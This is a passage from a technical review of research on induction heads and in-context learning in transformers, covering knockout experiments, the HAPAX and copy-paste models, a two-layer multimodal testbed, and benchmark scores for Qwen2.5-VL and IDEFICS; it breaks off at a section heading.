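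All models of the same size were trained for the same number of steps, with 65,536 tokens per step, so the snippets displaced some natural text. This raised perplexity, the exponential of the average loss, on held-out text. At 1 billion parameters, perplexity was 14.1 for the natural-only model and 14.9 for the versions trained on snippets. At 0.13 billion parameters, it was 21.8 for the natural-only model and about 26 for the others.

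Sabry and Belz scored the heads with the usual repeated-sequence test on 50,000 sequences, each with a span of 500 random tokens that appears twice. The long spans made it less likely that a model would score well just because it had learned the 20-token format.

The backward-copying score measured attention from a token to its own earlier occurrence. No head scored above about 0.04, even in models trained on reversed snippets. These low scores don't rule out backward copying, because the formula doesn't count attention directly to the token before the earlier occurrence.

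### Higher scores without better performance

As intended, the snippets made induction heads appear earlier in the two smaller models, by about three layers at 0.13 billion parameters and two layers at 0.5 billion, and slightly increased their number. The effect reversed at 1 billion parameters. The natural-only model's induction scores had earlier and higher peaks, and 12 of its top-scoring heads had a positive score, compared with six in the induction-trained model.

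The four versions of each model scored within about one point of each other on 14 standard benchmarks. The models often scored close to chance, so these benchmarks could hardly have shown differences between them. For example, the natural-only model with 1 billion parameters scored 27.7% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which random guessing averages 25%.

Sabry and Belz also tested the models on 19 simple tasks, such as capitalizing a word or choosing the first item in a list, with ten examples in each prompt. At 1 billion parameters, the natural-only model averaged 20.0% and the others about 15%. In choosing the first of three items, the natural-only model scored 69.4% and the induction-trained model scored 52.4%, even though the snippets added to the latter's training were meant to teach copying.

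They then set the output of the top 2% of heads in each layer, ranked by induction score, to zero. These models have so few heads per layer that 2% rounds up to one, which removes 12 of 144 heads in the smallest model and 30 of 720 in the largest. The control removed the same number of randomly chosen heads from each layer. The table below gives changes as percentages of each model's own accuracy, and the last column subtracts the control.

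| Parameters and training data | Accuracy on the 19 tasks | Induction heads removed | Random heads removed | Difference, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.13B, natural-only | 5.3 | −22.6% | +17.0% | −39.6 |
| 0.13B, induction | 4.1 | −4.9% | +7.3% | −12.2 |
| 0.13B, balanced | 5.2 | −19.2% | 0.0% | −19.2 |
| 0.5B, natural-only | 9.6 | −14.6% | −4.2% | −10.4 |
| 0.5B, induction | 7.8 | −10.3% | +3.8% | −14.1 |
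| 0.5B, balanced | 10.4 | −12.5% | 0.0% | −12.5 |
| 1B, natural-only | 20.0 | −19.5% | −4.0% | −15.5 |
| 1B, induction | 15.2 | −14.5% | −2.6% | −11.9 |
| 1B, balanced | 14.9 | −8.7% | −4.0% | −4.7 |

At every size, the model trained only on natural text lost the most performance when its induction heads were removed. Sabry and Belz conclude that a stronger induction signature does not necessarily mean that a model depends more on its induction heads. They suggest that training on the early snippets produced several heads that could copy and that remained as backups for one another, while natural text led the model to rely on fewer heads. Testing this would require scores from throughout training, but they measured only the finished models.

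The conclusion is plausible, but the knockouts support it less firmly than the raw losses suggest. The smallest models were only about 5% accurate, so the 17% relative gain from removing random heads was less than one percentage point. Shuffling the answers in the examples did not lower their accuracy, so they were barely learning the tasks from the prompt. At 0.5 billion parameters, the natural-only model lost less accuracy than the induction-trained model after subtracting the random-head control. At 1 billion, the natural-only model had the stronger signature and depended more on its induction heads, as expected if the signature were a good guide to that dependence.

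The evidence better supports the simpler claim that raising induction scores doesn't reliably improve in-context learning. In the 0.5-billion-parameter model, the induction snippets moved the induction heads earlier, while accuracy on the 19 tasks fell from 9.6% to 7.8%. Sabry and Belz note that the loss of natural text may explain part of this difference. They also caution that their snippets carry no meaning, that richer exercises might work better, and that the results may not extend to larger models or contexts longer than 1,024 tokens.

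### Suppressing the attention pattern without stopping copying

Şahin and colleagues wanted to prevent copying, so that they could see whether other kinds of in-context learning would develop without it. They began by adding a penalty to the training loss:

penalty = λ · (average induction score over all heads)

Here λ sets the strength of the penalty. When the penalty was calculated on random sequences, the model learned to avoid the pattern on those sequences but kept it on natural text. When the penalty was calculated on repeated passages in the training text, induction scores fell on both kinds of text, but the model could still repeat random sequences.

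In the sequence p q r s p, the usual induction head attends from the second p to q. The penalized model had learned to attend one position later, to r. This can work because an earlier head may already have recorded at r that the previous token was q, which is the correct next token. The induction score counts only attention to q, so it would miss this route.

Resetting induction heads during training also failed to suppress them. In a 160-million-parameter model, Şahin and colleagues gave new random weights to any head whose induction score passed 0.3, and the model ended up with about three times as many induction heads as one trained normally.

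Only the last method tried, HAPAX, suppressed copying. It excludes from the training loss every token that completes a pair already seen in the same context, so the model is no longer trained to copy. After 5,000 steps, a HAPAX model with 1 billion parameters could continue a repeated random sequence 13.3% of the time, against 93.7% for an ordinary model. A control that excluded the same number of tokens, chosen at random, scored 93.5%, so training on fewer tokens does not by itself explain the drop.

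Only one of the HAPAX model's 128 heads ever had an induction score above 0.8, compared with 12 in the ordinary model. But its average accuracy on 34 tasks that require more than copying was 19.5%, close to the ordinary model's 20.6%. The HAPAX model scored higher, 22.1% against 15.1%, when no example in the prompt had the same answer as the question. It still developed function-vector heads, which contributed to these tasks. A second pair of models, with 2.8 billion parameters, showed the same pattern.

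The results were different on tasks with the answer in the prompt. When asked to choose the first of three items, the ordinary model was right 94.9% of the time and the HAPAX model 19.1%. The scarcity of strong induction heads in the HAPAX model correctly indicated that it was weak at copying, but was a poor guide to its in-context learning in general.

### Better copying with fewer induction heads

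Godey and Artzi (2026), in *Copy-Paste Language Models*, gave models a separate component for copying. An ordinary language model ends with a layer that assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. A copy-paste model also has a pointer, which assigns probabilities to earlier positions in the context and proposes whatever tokens stand there. The model mixes the two predictions:

p(next token) = (1 − g) · p(vocabulary) + g · p(copy)

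The weight g, which the model computes afresh at each position, determines how much it relies on the pointer.

Godey and Artzi tested models with 1.7 billion parameters on random sequences repeated once. With 64 tokens in each half, the copy-paste models had four attention heads with an induction score above 0.3, while ordinary models had 13 to 15. Yet the copy-paste models copied better. Those with at least some layers that could attend to the whole context predicted the second half almost perfectly at every length tested. With 1,024 tokens in each half, an ordinary model had an average loss of 13.8, worse than the 10.8 from giving every token the same probability.

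The pointer probably did work that induction heads would otherwise have done, since it also has to select the position of the token to copy. Godey and Artzi's count covers only the ordinary attention heads, so using it to rank the models by copying ability would have put them in the wrong order. This is an extreme case because standard models have no such pointer, but it shows that counting induction heads does not measure copying ability.

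### One head against 24 random heads

A high score can also exaggerate what a particular head contributes. *Reading Without a Reader* (Saldaña Ulloa, 2026), which is mainly about how language models represent the tokens they read and write, tested this in eight small text models. In each model, Saldaña Ulloa set the output of the head with the highest induction score to zero and measured how much worse the model became at completing a repeated sequence, then removed 24 random heads, one at a time, as a control. The z-score is the number of standard deviations between the top head's effect and the average effect of the random heads.

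| Model | Highest induction score | Damage from removing that head | z-score | Damage from removing the same layer's MLP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DistilGPT-2 | 0.946 | 0.097 | −0.09 | 0.258 |
| GPT-2 | 0.935 | −0.056 | −1.50 | 0.123 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 0.964 | 0.009 | 0.08 | 0.109 |
| OPT-125M | 0.937 | 0.466 | 9.57 | 0.144 |
| OPT-350M | 0.949 | 0.039 | 0.48 | 0.096 |
| Pythia-70M | 0.869 | 1.413 | 0.89 | 2.158 |
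| Pythia-160M | 0.978 | 1.652 | 4.25 | 0.650 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.971 | 0.094 | 2.07 | −0.270 |

The top heads in GPT-2 and OPT-125M have nearly identical induction scores, 0.935 and 0.937. Removing the one in OPT-125M did far more damage than removing a random head, while removing the one in GPT-2 slightly improved copying. The most likely explanation is that GPT-2 has other heads that can do the same job, but a test that removes one head at a time can't confirm this.

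Removing Pythia-70M's top head did the second-largest damage in the table, but in the control, the effects of removing random heads varied so much that this was not unusual.

The effect was significant in OPT-125M, Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M. All three had a p-value of 0.04 (1/25), the smallest possible with only 24 random heads. Saldaña Ulloa did not correct for testing eight models, so the result for Pythia-410M, with a z-score of 2.07, is much less secure than the other two.

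In the other five models, removing the MLP in the same layer did more damage than removing the head. Saldaña Ulloa therefore claims only that induction circuits contribute to in-context learning, not that attention matters more than the MLPs. The comparison is rough because an MLP is much larger than a single head and, as Fittschen and colleagues found, setting an MLP's output to zero can disrupt later heads that depend only on a constant signal from it.

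Other experiments have used stricter controls. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) compares five selected heads in a 144-head model with 1,000 random sets of five, and with another 1,000 sets that exclude the selected heads and take the same number of heads from each layer. *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning* (2026) draws its control heads from outside the 300 with the highest induction scores. Without this exclusion, a random set could include induction heads, which would make the control look more harmful and the selected heads less important.

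### False positives and false negatives

A head can have a high induction score and still not help the model copy. Şahin and colleagues found that six of the ten highest-scoring heads in their HAPAX model made the correct token less likely, compared with two in the ordinary model. A head can also copy correctly but be unnecessary because other heads do the same thing, as may be the case in GPT-2. Or it can matter for copying but not for the task the researcher is studying.

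Part of a head's induction score may not come from learning to copy. Şahin and colleagues inserted the output of a trained layer, which included information about previous tokens, into an untrained copy of the same model. The highest induction score among the untrained heads rose from 0.076 to 0.122. That is far below the usual cutoffs, but some of those heads later became the strongest induction heads in the trained model.

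A low score can also be wrong if the model reads the answer from a neighboring position or copies with a component that the test doesn't cover. If the model learns the task from the prompt without copying at all, the low score is accurate but is weak evidence about in-context learning.

Knockouts with a good control can expose many of the false positives, but they are much less useful for finding false negatives if researchers use the induction score to choose which heads to remove. If the score misses the heads that do the copying, removing the selected heads will have little effect, and a researcher may wrongly conclude that the model doesn't depend on copying. It is safer to measure copying directly and to remove every head in turn, whatever its score. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* uses this approach, but removing heads one at a time can still miss those that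 compensate for each other.

False negatives are a particular concern for vision-language models. An image spans many tokens, so a head might retrieve the image's label from any of several positions. An induction score that counts attention to only one of those positions could be low even for a head that retrieves labels well.

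## The two-layer multimodal transformer of Huang and colleagues

In the main experiments of Huang and colleagues, the two "modalities" are two families of random vectors, but training follows the usual order for a vision-language model. The transformer first learns from one modality, which stands in for text, and then receives the other through a projector.

### From handwritten characters to random vectors

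The task is based on an experiment on why language models learn in context without being explicitly trained to. In *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Chan, Santoro and colleagues (2022) trained 12-layer transformers on sequences of eight image-label pairs followed by an image to label. The images came from Omniglot, a collection of 1,623 handwritten characters with 20 drawings of each. Each character kept the same label throughout training, so a model could memorise the labels. It could also copy a label when the same character had appeared earlier in the sequence.

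Chan and colleagues used two tests to separate these strategies. To measure in-context learning, they showed the model four examples each of two characters it had never seen, randomly labeling one character 0 and the other 1. To measure in-weight learning, they showed familiar characters without repeating any, so the model could find the answer only in its weights.

In-context learning got stronger, and in-weight learning weaker, when characters recurred within a sequence and when the training data contained more characters. More variation between drawings of the same character had the same effect. This surprised the researchers because variation makes the whole task harder, but it hurt memorising more than copying. The two kinds of learning coexisted only when some characters were much more common than others, with a skew close to that of words in natural language. Even then, the model memorised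 only the common characters. Recurrent networks, an older design without attention, never learned in context from the same data.

In *The Mechanistic Basis of Data Dependence and Abrupt Learning*, Reddy (2024) reproduced these effects with random vectors in place of pictures. The network had two attention layers with one head each, followed by a small classifier. Reddy also tracked the attention patterns during training. Huang and colleagues adapted both the artificial data and these measurements.

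### How the artificial data work

Each class has a prototype μ, a random vector that stays fixed. To make an item of class k, the program adds fresh random noise η to the prototype:

x = (μ_k + ε η) / √(1 + ε²)

Items made this way form a Gaussian mixture, because the items in each class are normally distributed around its prototype. The components of μ and η have mean zero and variance 1/D, where D is the number of dimensions (64 for the first modality and 32 for the second). Both vectors therefore have a length of about one, and the division keeps the item's length at about one too.

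ε sets how much items of the same class differ. The average dot product of two items from one class is about 1/(1 + ε²), which is 0.99 at the default ε = 0.1 and 0.55 at ε = 0.9. For items from different classes, the average is zero, with a typical spread of 1/√D, or 0.13 to 0.18. Matching in the default task is therefore close to exact, unlike recognizing an object in two different photographs.

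A prompt with two modalities has eight examples, each consisting of an item x from the first modality, an item x′ from the second and their shared label ℓ. A pair without a label follows:

x₁, x₁′, ℓ₁, x₂, x₂′, ℓ₂, …, x₈, x₈′, ℓ₈, x_q, x_q′

The model has to predict the missing label. At least one example belongs to the same class as the final pair. The second modality uses 16 of the 32 labels. Since there are many more classes than labels, different classes often share a label, much as "dog" covers many breeds.

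Besides ε, the experimenter controls three properties of the data:

- The number of classes, K₁ in the first modality and K₂ in the second.
- The burstiness B, which is how many times each class in the prompt appears there. Eight examples contain eight classes if B = 1 and only two if B = 4.
- The Zipf exponent α, which makes the frequency of the k-th most common class proportional to k^(−α). All classes are equally common if α = 0.

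Huang and colleagues measured in-context learning in two ways and averaged the results. One test uses new classes, whose labels the model can learn only from the prompt. The other uses classes from training but shuffles their labels, and an answer is correct if it follows the prompt's labels rather than the memorised ones. To measure in-weight learning, they used a final item whose class appears in training but not among the prompt's examples.

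Chance accuracy depends on which labels the model guesses among. A random choice among the second modality's 16 labels is right 6.25% of the time. A model that has learned to answer with a label from the prompt, but not which one, will be right about one time in eight if B = 1 and one time in two if B = 4. Chan and colleagues excluded this partial success by comparing only the two labels in the prompt, which makes chance 50%. In Huang and colleagues' testbed, an accuracy of 0.5 at B = 4 can look like substantial in-context learning when the model is only guessing among the labels in the prompt.

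### With one modality, larger models memorise more

Reddy's network lacked several components of current language models. Huang and colleagues used a two-layer transformer with the normalization, activation function and position encoding typical of those models. They first trained it on one modality. More classes, more burstiness and more within-class variation again favored in-context learning, and α = 1 again gave the best balance between the two kinds of learning.

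Reddy's network always ended up memorising when the training data included any sequences with randomly drawn classes. But in an earlier workshop paper, *Towards understanding multimodal in-context learning*, Huang, Roth and colleagues found that their model could still learn strongly in context from such a mixture, provided K and B were high.

They then varied the model's size, from two to eight layers and from one to 16 heads. To compare how much each size needed from the data, they combined the number of classes and the burstiness into one figure, K·√B, and looked for the value at which in-context accuracy passed 0.95. Larger models needed higher values and, when trained on the same data, relied more on memorising. Adding heads had a stronger effect than adding layers.

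Huang and colleagues attribute this to the extra heads giving the model more separate places to store associations between items and labels. Memorising them then becomes an easy way to reduce the loss before the induction circuit forms. Their explanation fits the results, but they didn't test it by locating the stored associations. The larger models could still learn in context if the data were varied enough.

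### Rotary encoding makes the circuit harder to learn

A transformer needs some way to represent the order of its tokens. An absolute encoding gives each position its own vector. Rotary position encoding, which most current language models use, instead rotates each query and key by an angle proportional to its position. If R_t is the rotation for position t, the attention score between positions t and s is

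(R_t q) · (R_s k) = q · R_(s−t) k

so the position enters only through the distance between the two tokens.

In the testbed, switching from absolute to rotary encoding lowered in-context accuracy when the data were otherwise the same, both with one modality and with two. The previous-token pattern in the first layer became faint, even though rotary encoding might be expected to help a previous-token head, which always attends at a distance of one. The induction pattern in the second layer became more diffuse, although the correct label could still receive the most attention.

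Huang and colleagues suggest that a rotation gives the model a less distinct signal for "one step back" than separate position vectors do. They also tried ALiBi, which lowers attention scores in proportion to distance, and a hybrid of absolute and rotary encoding. ALiBi did about as badly as rotary encoding, and the hybrid fell between absolute and rotary. All four did worse on longer prompts, but with varied data and only eight examples, all four could reach nearly perfect accuracy.

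Rotary encoding therefore increases the variety that the model needs, which is a weaker claim than the paper's conclusion that it "universally suppresses this capability". Results from large text models also support the weaker claim. The Pythia models use rotary encoding, and the three that Saldaña Ulloa tested each had a head with a high induction score.

### A second modality needs far fewer classes

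For the two-modality experiments, Huang and colleagues first trained the transformer on the first modality alone, with 8,192 classes, until it could learn in context. They then added the second modality through a small MLP projector and trained the projector and transformer together on prompts containing items from both modalities.

In-context accuracy was nearly perfect with 256 classes in the second modality and B = 4. This gives a data requirement of 512 by the K·√B measure, while the one-modality models needed values in the thousands. The researchers conclude that the first stage builds the copying circuit and that the second modality only has to supply items the circuit can distinguish. Consistent with this, raising within-class variation helped much more in the second modality than in the first, where the model already represented the classes well. In-context and in-weight learning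 were best balanced when both modalities had about the same skew, with α near 1.

Larger transformers now needed less varied data to reach an accuracy of 0.95, the opposite of the effect size had before. Huang and colleagues explain that a model that can already learn in context uses the added capacity to fit in the second modality. This explanation depends on the first stage having succeeded, because a large transformer that had memorized the data in that stage instead would have no copying circuit to reuse. The result therefore doesn't mean that size favors in-context learning whenever there are two modalities. Huang and colleagues still use it to predict that larger versions of Qwen2.5-VL should learn better from examples with images.

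The design may also make the second stage easier than its counterpart in a real model. The final pair contains an item from each modality, so a transformer that learned the first stage perfectly could in principle ignore the second modality and match x_q to the earlier x items. When someone shows a vision-language model a photograph of an object and asks for the object's invented name, the prompt usually contains no text that also identifies the object. Huang and colleagues checked for this shortcut by blanking out one modality at a time, as discussed below.

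### Training on both from the start reverses the asymmetry

The first modality might matter more because of something about its data, or simply because the model learned it first. Huang and colleagues tested this by training new transformers on both modalities from scratch, with the tokens in the same order as before. These are the in-context accuracies with B = 4:

| Classes in second modality (K₂) | K₁ = 2,048 | K₁ = 4,096 | K₁ = 8,192 | K₁ = 16,384 |
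|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,048 | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| 4,096 | 0.57 | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.56 |
| 8,192 | 0.88 | 0.95 | 0.88 | 0.96 |
| 16,384 | 0.89 | 0.87 | 0.58 | 0.88 |

Accuracy now depended on the second modality. Multiplying K₁ by eight made almost no difference in the first two rows, while doubling K₂ from 4,096 to 8,192 raised accuracy by about 0.3 or more in every column. The scores in the first two rows are barely better than picking one of the prompt's two classes at random. One cell, at 0.58, is an exception. With B = 1, no combination scored above 0.31.

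Without pretraining, 256 classes in the second modality would presumably have been far too few, because even 4,096 were not enough. This supports the idea that the model had already learned most of what it needed during pretraining.

The order of the tokens may explain the reversal. In each example, the label comes right after x′, the item from the second modality, so a previous-token head, which looks one step back, records x′ at the label's position. The prompt also ends with an item from the second modality, x_q′, so the induction head can match x_q′ to the recorded x′ and copy the label. To use the first modality in the same way, the model would have to look two steps back from each label and carry x_q forward to the final position. A model trained from scratch learns the simpler method, so its success depends on how varied the second modality is.

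This is a convincing account of the circuit, but the experiment doesn't isolate token order. The second modality also has fewer dimensions and fewer labels, and it passes through a projector. Putting x′ before x in each example would separate the effect of order from the effects of these other differences. If order is the cause, the first modality should become the important one.

### Omniglot and Mini-ImageNet

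Real images are harder to tell apart than random vectors, so Huang and colleagues replaced the second modality with images while keeping the first artificial. With Omniglot characters, more classes and more burstiness again improved in-context learning, and 256 image classes were again enough for high accuracy after pretraining on 8,192 artificial classes.

Huang and colleagues repeated the second stage with Mini-ImageNet, a set of small photographs of objects, using 16, 32 or 64 classes. An image encoder trained on all 64 classes supplied the vectors, and they trained only the projector during the second stage. Accuracy again rose with the number of classes and with burstiness, so this trend carries over to photographs. With 16 classes and B = 4, accuracy was about 0.58, which they describe as "non-trivial" in-context learning and as confirmation that a few classes suffice. But the prompt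 contained only two classes, so guessing between them would give about 0.5, and the result is weak evidence that 16 classes are enough.

In-context learning on Omniglot images also improved when the encoder classified characters more accurately, but the encoder's size made no clear difference. The benefit of greater accuracy leveled off when the transformer stayed frozen but continued when the transformer could also adapt.

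In an experiment with artificial data, as the second modality's vectors grew from 32 to 512 dimensions, the projector aligned them less well with the first modality, and accuracy fell. In the earlier workshop paper, Huang and colleagues report an accuracy of 0.32 without an encoder and 0.33 with a larger projector that had as many parameters as an encoder would have added. A pretrained encoder raised accuracy to 0.86 when only the projector was trainable and to 1.00 when the transformer was trainable too. The projector's size was therefore not the main obstacle. An induction head can match two items only if their vectors are similar, and much of that similarity comes from the encoder.

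### Four measurements of the circuit

Huang and colleagues used four measures, all closely based on Reddy's, to track the circuit even when its attention patterns are faint. Below, A_m(i → j) is the attention from position i to position j in layer m, T is the length of the sequence and q is its final position.

Previous-token head strength, or PHStrength, is the average attention from each token to the one before it:

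PHStrength_m = 1/(T − 1) · Σ A_m(i → i − 1)

A second version uses position i − 2, in case the model learns to skip over one of the two items before a label.

Induction head strength, or IndStrength, is the average attention from the final token to the positions in P, which come right after the examples of the matching class and hold their labels:

IndStrength_m = 1/|P| · Σ_(j in P) A_m(q → j)

Target label association, or TLA, is the total attention from the final token to all label positions Y, whether or not they match:

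TLA_m = Σ_(j in Y) A_m(q → j)

Context-label accuracy, or CLA, doesn't involve attention. It is the probability that the predicted label ŷ is any of the labels in the prompt:

CLA = P(ŷ is one of y₁, …, y₈)

Suppose B = 4, so four of the eight labels match. If the final token's attention weight is 0.20 on each matching label and 0.04 on each of the others, IndStrength is 0.20 and TLA is 0.96. If the weight is 0.12 on all eight labels, TLA is still 0.96, but IndStrength falls to 0.12 and the model has no basis for choosing. CLA could be perfect in both cases, so only IndStrength reflects whether the model has found the right examples.

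The example also shows that IndStrength depends on the number of matching examples as well as the quality of the head, which makes it a flawed way to compare runs with different burstiness. Attention weights add up to one, and IndStrength averages them over the B matching positions, so it can't exceed 1/B. Even a perfect head can score no more than 0.25 when B = 4, compared with 1.00 when B = 1.

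Reddy's experiments show why measuring CLA separately is useful. With 32 possible labels and eight in the prompt, the network first learned to answer with an arbitrary label from the prompt, which raised its accuracy from about 1/32 to 1/8. The induction head appeared later and abruptly. Singh and colleagues' model similarly plateaued at 50% accuracy because it had narrowed five possible labels to the two in the prompt.

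Reddy then tested whether this early phase helps the induction head form. In a simplified network, preventing the final token from favoring label positions in general made no difference to the later jump, so a high TLA isn't necessary for it. But when every possible label appeared in every prompt, so that choosing one from the prompt gave no advantage, only two of six runs learned in context, which suggests that learning to answer from the prompt does help the induction head form.

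### How well the measurements predict accuracy

Huang and colleagues trained many models on data with different properties and calculated the correlation between each measure and in-context accuracy:

| Measure | One modality | Two modalities |
|---|---|---|
| PHStrength, layer 1, one token back | 0.72 | 0.58 |
| PHStrength, layer 1, two tokens back | not applicable | 0.48 |
| IndStrength, layer 2 | 0.61 | 0.70 |
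| TLA, layer 1 | 0.59 | 0.51 |
| TLA, layer 2 | 0.11 | 0.56 |
| CLA | 0.65 | 0.02 |

With one modality, the models that learned best in context had strong previous-token heads. In the two-modality stage, IndStrength became the best predictor of in-context learning. During that stage, previous-token attention and CLA stayed roughly constant, while IndStrength rose along with accuracy. The change in predictor and these training curves are the basis for the claim that the second stage refines the circuit instead of building a new one.

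The models had learned to use the prompt in the first stage, and CLA stayed close to its maximum in all of them. Because CLA hardly varied, it couldn't correlate strongly with anything, so its correlation of 0.02 doesn't mean that using the prompt had become unimportant.

Huang and colleagues also conclude that the model kept attending one token back and didn't learn to skip over an item, because the two-token version of PHStrength had a "negligible" correlation with accuracy. In their full results, that correlation is 0.48, not far below the 0.58 for the one-token version. The stability of the one-token pattern during training is better evidence for their conclusion, but the correlations don't rule out some attention to the item two places back.

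They next trained a random forest, a statistical model that averages many decision trees, to predict a run's accuracy from these measures. PHStrength in layer 1 and IndStrength in layer 2 alone explained 91% of the variance in accuracy with one modality and 90% with two. Adding TLA in layer 1 raised both figures to 96%, and using every measure raised them to 97% and 98%. A straight-line fit to IndStrength alone would explain only 49% in the two-modality case (the square of the 0.70 correlation), so the forest must be capturing thresholds or combinations that a simple correlation misses.

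This is impressive for two numbers taken from attention patterns, but predicting accuracy doesn't show that these patterns cause it. The same changes in the data affect both, and the forest would predict accuracy equally well if some unmeasured part of the model were doing the task and developing at the same pace.

### Knocking out the two heads

Huang and colleagues therefore removed the head with the highest PHStrength in layer 1 and the head with the highest IndStrength in layer 2, one at a time, by setting their attention to zero in a trained two-modality model:

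| Condition | In-context accuracy |
|---|---|
| Intact model | 0.970 |
| Previous-token head removed | 0.199 |
| Induction head removed | 0.062 |

Both heads were necessary. The last figure is almost exactly one in sixteen, the accuracy of guessing at random among all the second modality's labels. Without its induction head, the model apparently could no longer use the prompt's labels at all. A model that had lost only the ability to match would still choose a label from the prompt, and with the default B = 4 it would be right about half the time.

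The knockout is a less specific test than the name "label-matching head" suggests. If a layer has only one head, as in Reddy's network and in the smallest model of the size comparison, removing that head removes all of the layer's attention, so matching, copying and any other use of earlier tokens disappear together. A random-head control is also impossible, because there is no other head in the layer. A more selective intervention would keep the head's total attention to labels the same but spread it evenly over them. If the head's contribution is to find the match, accuracy should then fall to about 0.5 while CLA stays high.

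To test whether the model used a one-modality shortcut, Huang and colleagues replaced all second-modality items with zeros, and accuracy fell from 0.967 to 0.336. Replacing the first-modality items instead reduced it to 0.063, again chance level for sixteen labels. They conclude that the model combines both modalities and that the circuit remains anchored in the first one.

The first part of this conclusion holds at least in the sense that the trained model fails when either input is removed. But from their account of the circuit, one would expect blanking out the second modality to do more damage than blanking out the first. If the previous-token head attends one step back from each label, it records the second-modality item there, and the prompt also ends with a second-modality item. Blanking out the first modality should therefore leave that route intact. Yet blanking out the first modality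 did the most damage, and the model stopped using the prompt's labels altogether.

The circuit may use the first-modality item two steps back, as the correlation of 0.48 might suggest. Or zeros may disrupt the model for reasons unrelated to matching. Every training example included a first-modality item, and a zero vector resembles none of them. Zeroing was misleading in the same way in the MLP test by Fittschen and colleagues. Replacing each first-modality item with one from a random class would remove the information needed for matching but keep the input familiar. If accuracy stayed high, the circuit would be matching on the second modality, and the "anchor" in the first would be little more than a dependence on familiar-looking input.

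## Checking Qwen2.5-VL for the effect of size and for inherited heads

In 2025, Huang and colleagues presented their two-layer experiments in a workshop paper that tested no released model. The January 2026 version of the full paper still lacked the head-by-head study of Qwen2.5-VL-3B, which they added in the May version. In that study, they compared the model with its text backbone, knocked out heads and tracked heads during fine-tuning. Also in May, Huang (2026) announced that ICML, a leading machine-learning conference, had accepted the paper, and wrote that the team had validated its findings on production-scale models such as Qwen2.5-VL.

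The paper is less consistent about how much its evidence shows. An earlier version called its observations on released models a "supplementary check" and said they were not meant to explain how those models work. The later version's appendix calls the fine-tuning result "a strong end-to-end test" of the testbed's account, a much stronger description than "qualitative bridge," the phrase used in the limitations section.

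The testbed suggests at least five predictions about released models, and the evidence differs for each:

- Size: a larger language model should learn better from examples with images.
- Strength: models that learn better in context should have stronger previous-token and induction heads.
- Inheritance: a vision-language model should use the same heads as the text model it started from.
- Necessity: removing those heads should greatly reduce in-context learning.
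- Refinement: more training on image examples should sharpen the induction heads and leave the previous-token heads alone.

The knockouts and the fine-tuning address the last two. For the first three, the evidence consists of benchmark scores and attention measurements.

### The VL-ICL tasks

Researchers used to test in-context learning with images mainly by asking models to caption pictures or answer questions about them. Zong, Bohdal and Hospedales (2024) found in *VL-ICL Bench* that examples barely help with either task, because the models can already do both. The models mostly learn the expected style of answer from the examples. For instance, one dataset marks some questions "Unanswerable", so a model that replies "I don't know" gets no credit until the examples show it the expected word. When Zong and colleagues had a language model judge the answers by meaning instead of requiring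 an exact match, nearly all the benefit of the examples disappeared.

They built a benchmark of tasks that a model has to work out from the examples. Huang and colleagues used the six that have text answers:

- Open-MI shows photographs of two kinds of object labeled with invented names, such as "dax" and "perpo", and asks for the name of the object in a new photograph. The photographs come from Mini-ImageNet.
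- Matching-MI shows pairs of photographs, each with an invented keyword for whether the two objects belong to the same class. The model must choose the keyword for a new pair.
- CLEVR shows a computer-generated scene with a property, such as "color: red", and the model must work out that the answer is the number of objects with that property.
- Operator induction shows a picture of a sum such as "1 ? 3 = 4". The model must infer whether the question mark means plus, minus or times and apply it to new numbers.
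- The interleaved version of operator induction puts the two numbers in separate images.
- TextOCR shows a photograph with a red rectangle around some text, and the model must learn to copy out that text.

Open-MI is closest to the testbed because the model has to find the matching example and copy its label. Huang and colleagues used it for all their work on individual heads.

On Open-MI, as in a testbed prompt with two classes, a model that has learned only to answer with one of the prompt's names will be right about half the time. Zong and colleagues instead describe the chance rate on Open-MI as effectively zero, because the model can write anything.

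### Both larger models score higher

Huang and colleagues compared two sizes of Qwen2.5-VL and two of IDEFICS, an older family of open vision-language models. (They sometimes call the largest model "IDEFICS2-80B", but Zong and colleagues list the second version of IDEFICS separately, with eight billion parameters.) The scores are percentages of correct answers:

| Task | Test questions | Qwen2.5-VL-3B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | IDEFICS-9B | IDEFICS-80B |
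|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLEVR | 200 | 5.50 | 7.50 | 30.33 | 32.43 |
| Matching-MI | 400 | 54.25 | 58.75 | 0.00 | 28.30 |
| Open-MI | 200 | 58.75 | 62.75 | 59.17 | 61.50 |
| Operator induction | 60 | 8.35 | 8.50 | 14.44 | 21.67 |
| Operator induction, interleaved | 60 | 10.00 | 11.35 | 15.00 | 36.67 |
| TextOCR | 200 | 46.50 | 48.50 | 28.00 | 29.50 |
| Average | | 30.56 | 32.89 | 24.49 | 35.01 |

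The larger model did better on every task in both families, and this consistency is the best evidence for the prediction. Most of the differences are small. On a 200-question test, a score near 60% has a standard error of about 3.5 percentage points, so the larger Qwen model's four-point gain on Open-MI could easily be noise. Its 0.15-point gain on operator induction amounts to less than a tenth of one question, so the scores presumably average several runs.

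A model that guesses between the two names in Open-MI will also get about half the questions right. If a model instead finds the matching example in a fraction f of the questions and guesses between the names in the rest, its accuracy is f + (1 − f)/2. A score of 58.75% then gives f = 0.175, and 62.75% gives f = 0.255. On this assumption, even the larger Qwen model found the match in only about a quarter of the questions.

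The average IDEFICS gain is much larger, at 10.52 points, and two tasks account for about 79% of it. Matching-MI rose by 28.30 points and interleaved operator induction by 21.67, while the other four tasks rose by a combined 13.16. On Open-MI, the larger model was only 2.33 points better.

The rise on Matching-MI is especially hard to interpret because IDEFICS-9B scored exactly 0.00. The task has only two valid answers, so a model that picked between them at random would be right about half the time if both were equally common. To score zero on 400 questions, a model must either choose the wrong answer every time or hardly ever write one of the accepted keywords. The second is far more likely. IDEFICS-80B's score of 28.30% is also well below the rate for guessing, so it probably failed in the same way on many questions. The larger model may therefore have scored higher mainly because it was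 better at giving an answer in the expected form.

Zong and colleagues acknowledge that learning the form of an answer is a kind of in-context learning, but the testbed measures a different ability. They demonstrated the problem on captioning and visual questions, not on Matching-MI, so format failure is only inferred here. Anyone with the models' written answers could check this by counting how many contain either keyword. Without Matching-MI, the average IDEFICS gain falls to 6.97 points.

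### Why the comparison doesn't isolate size

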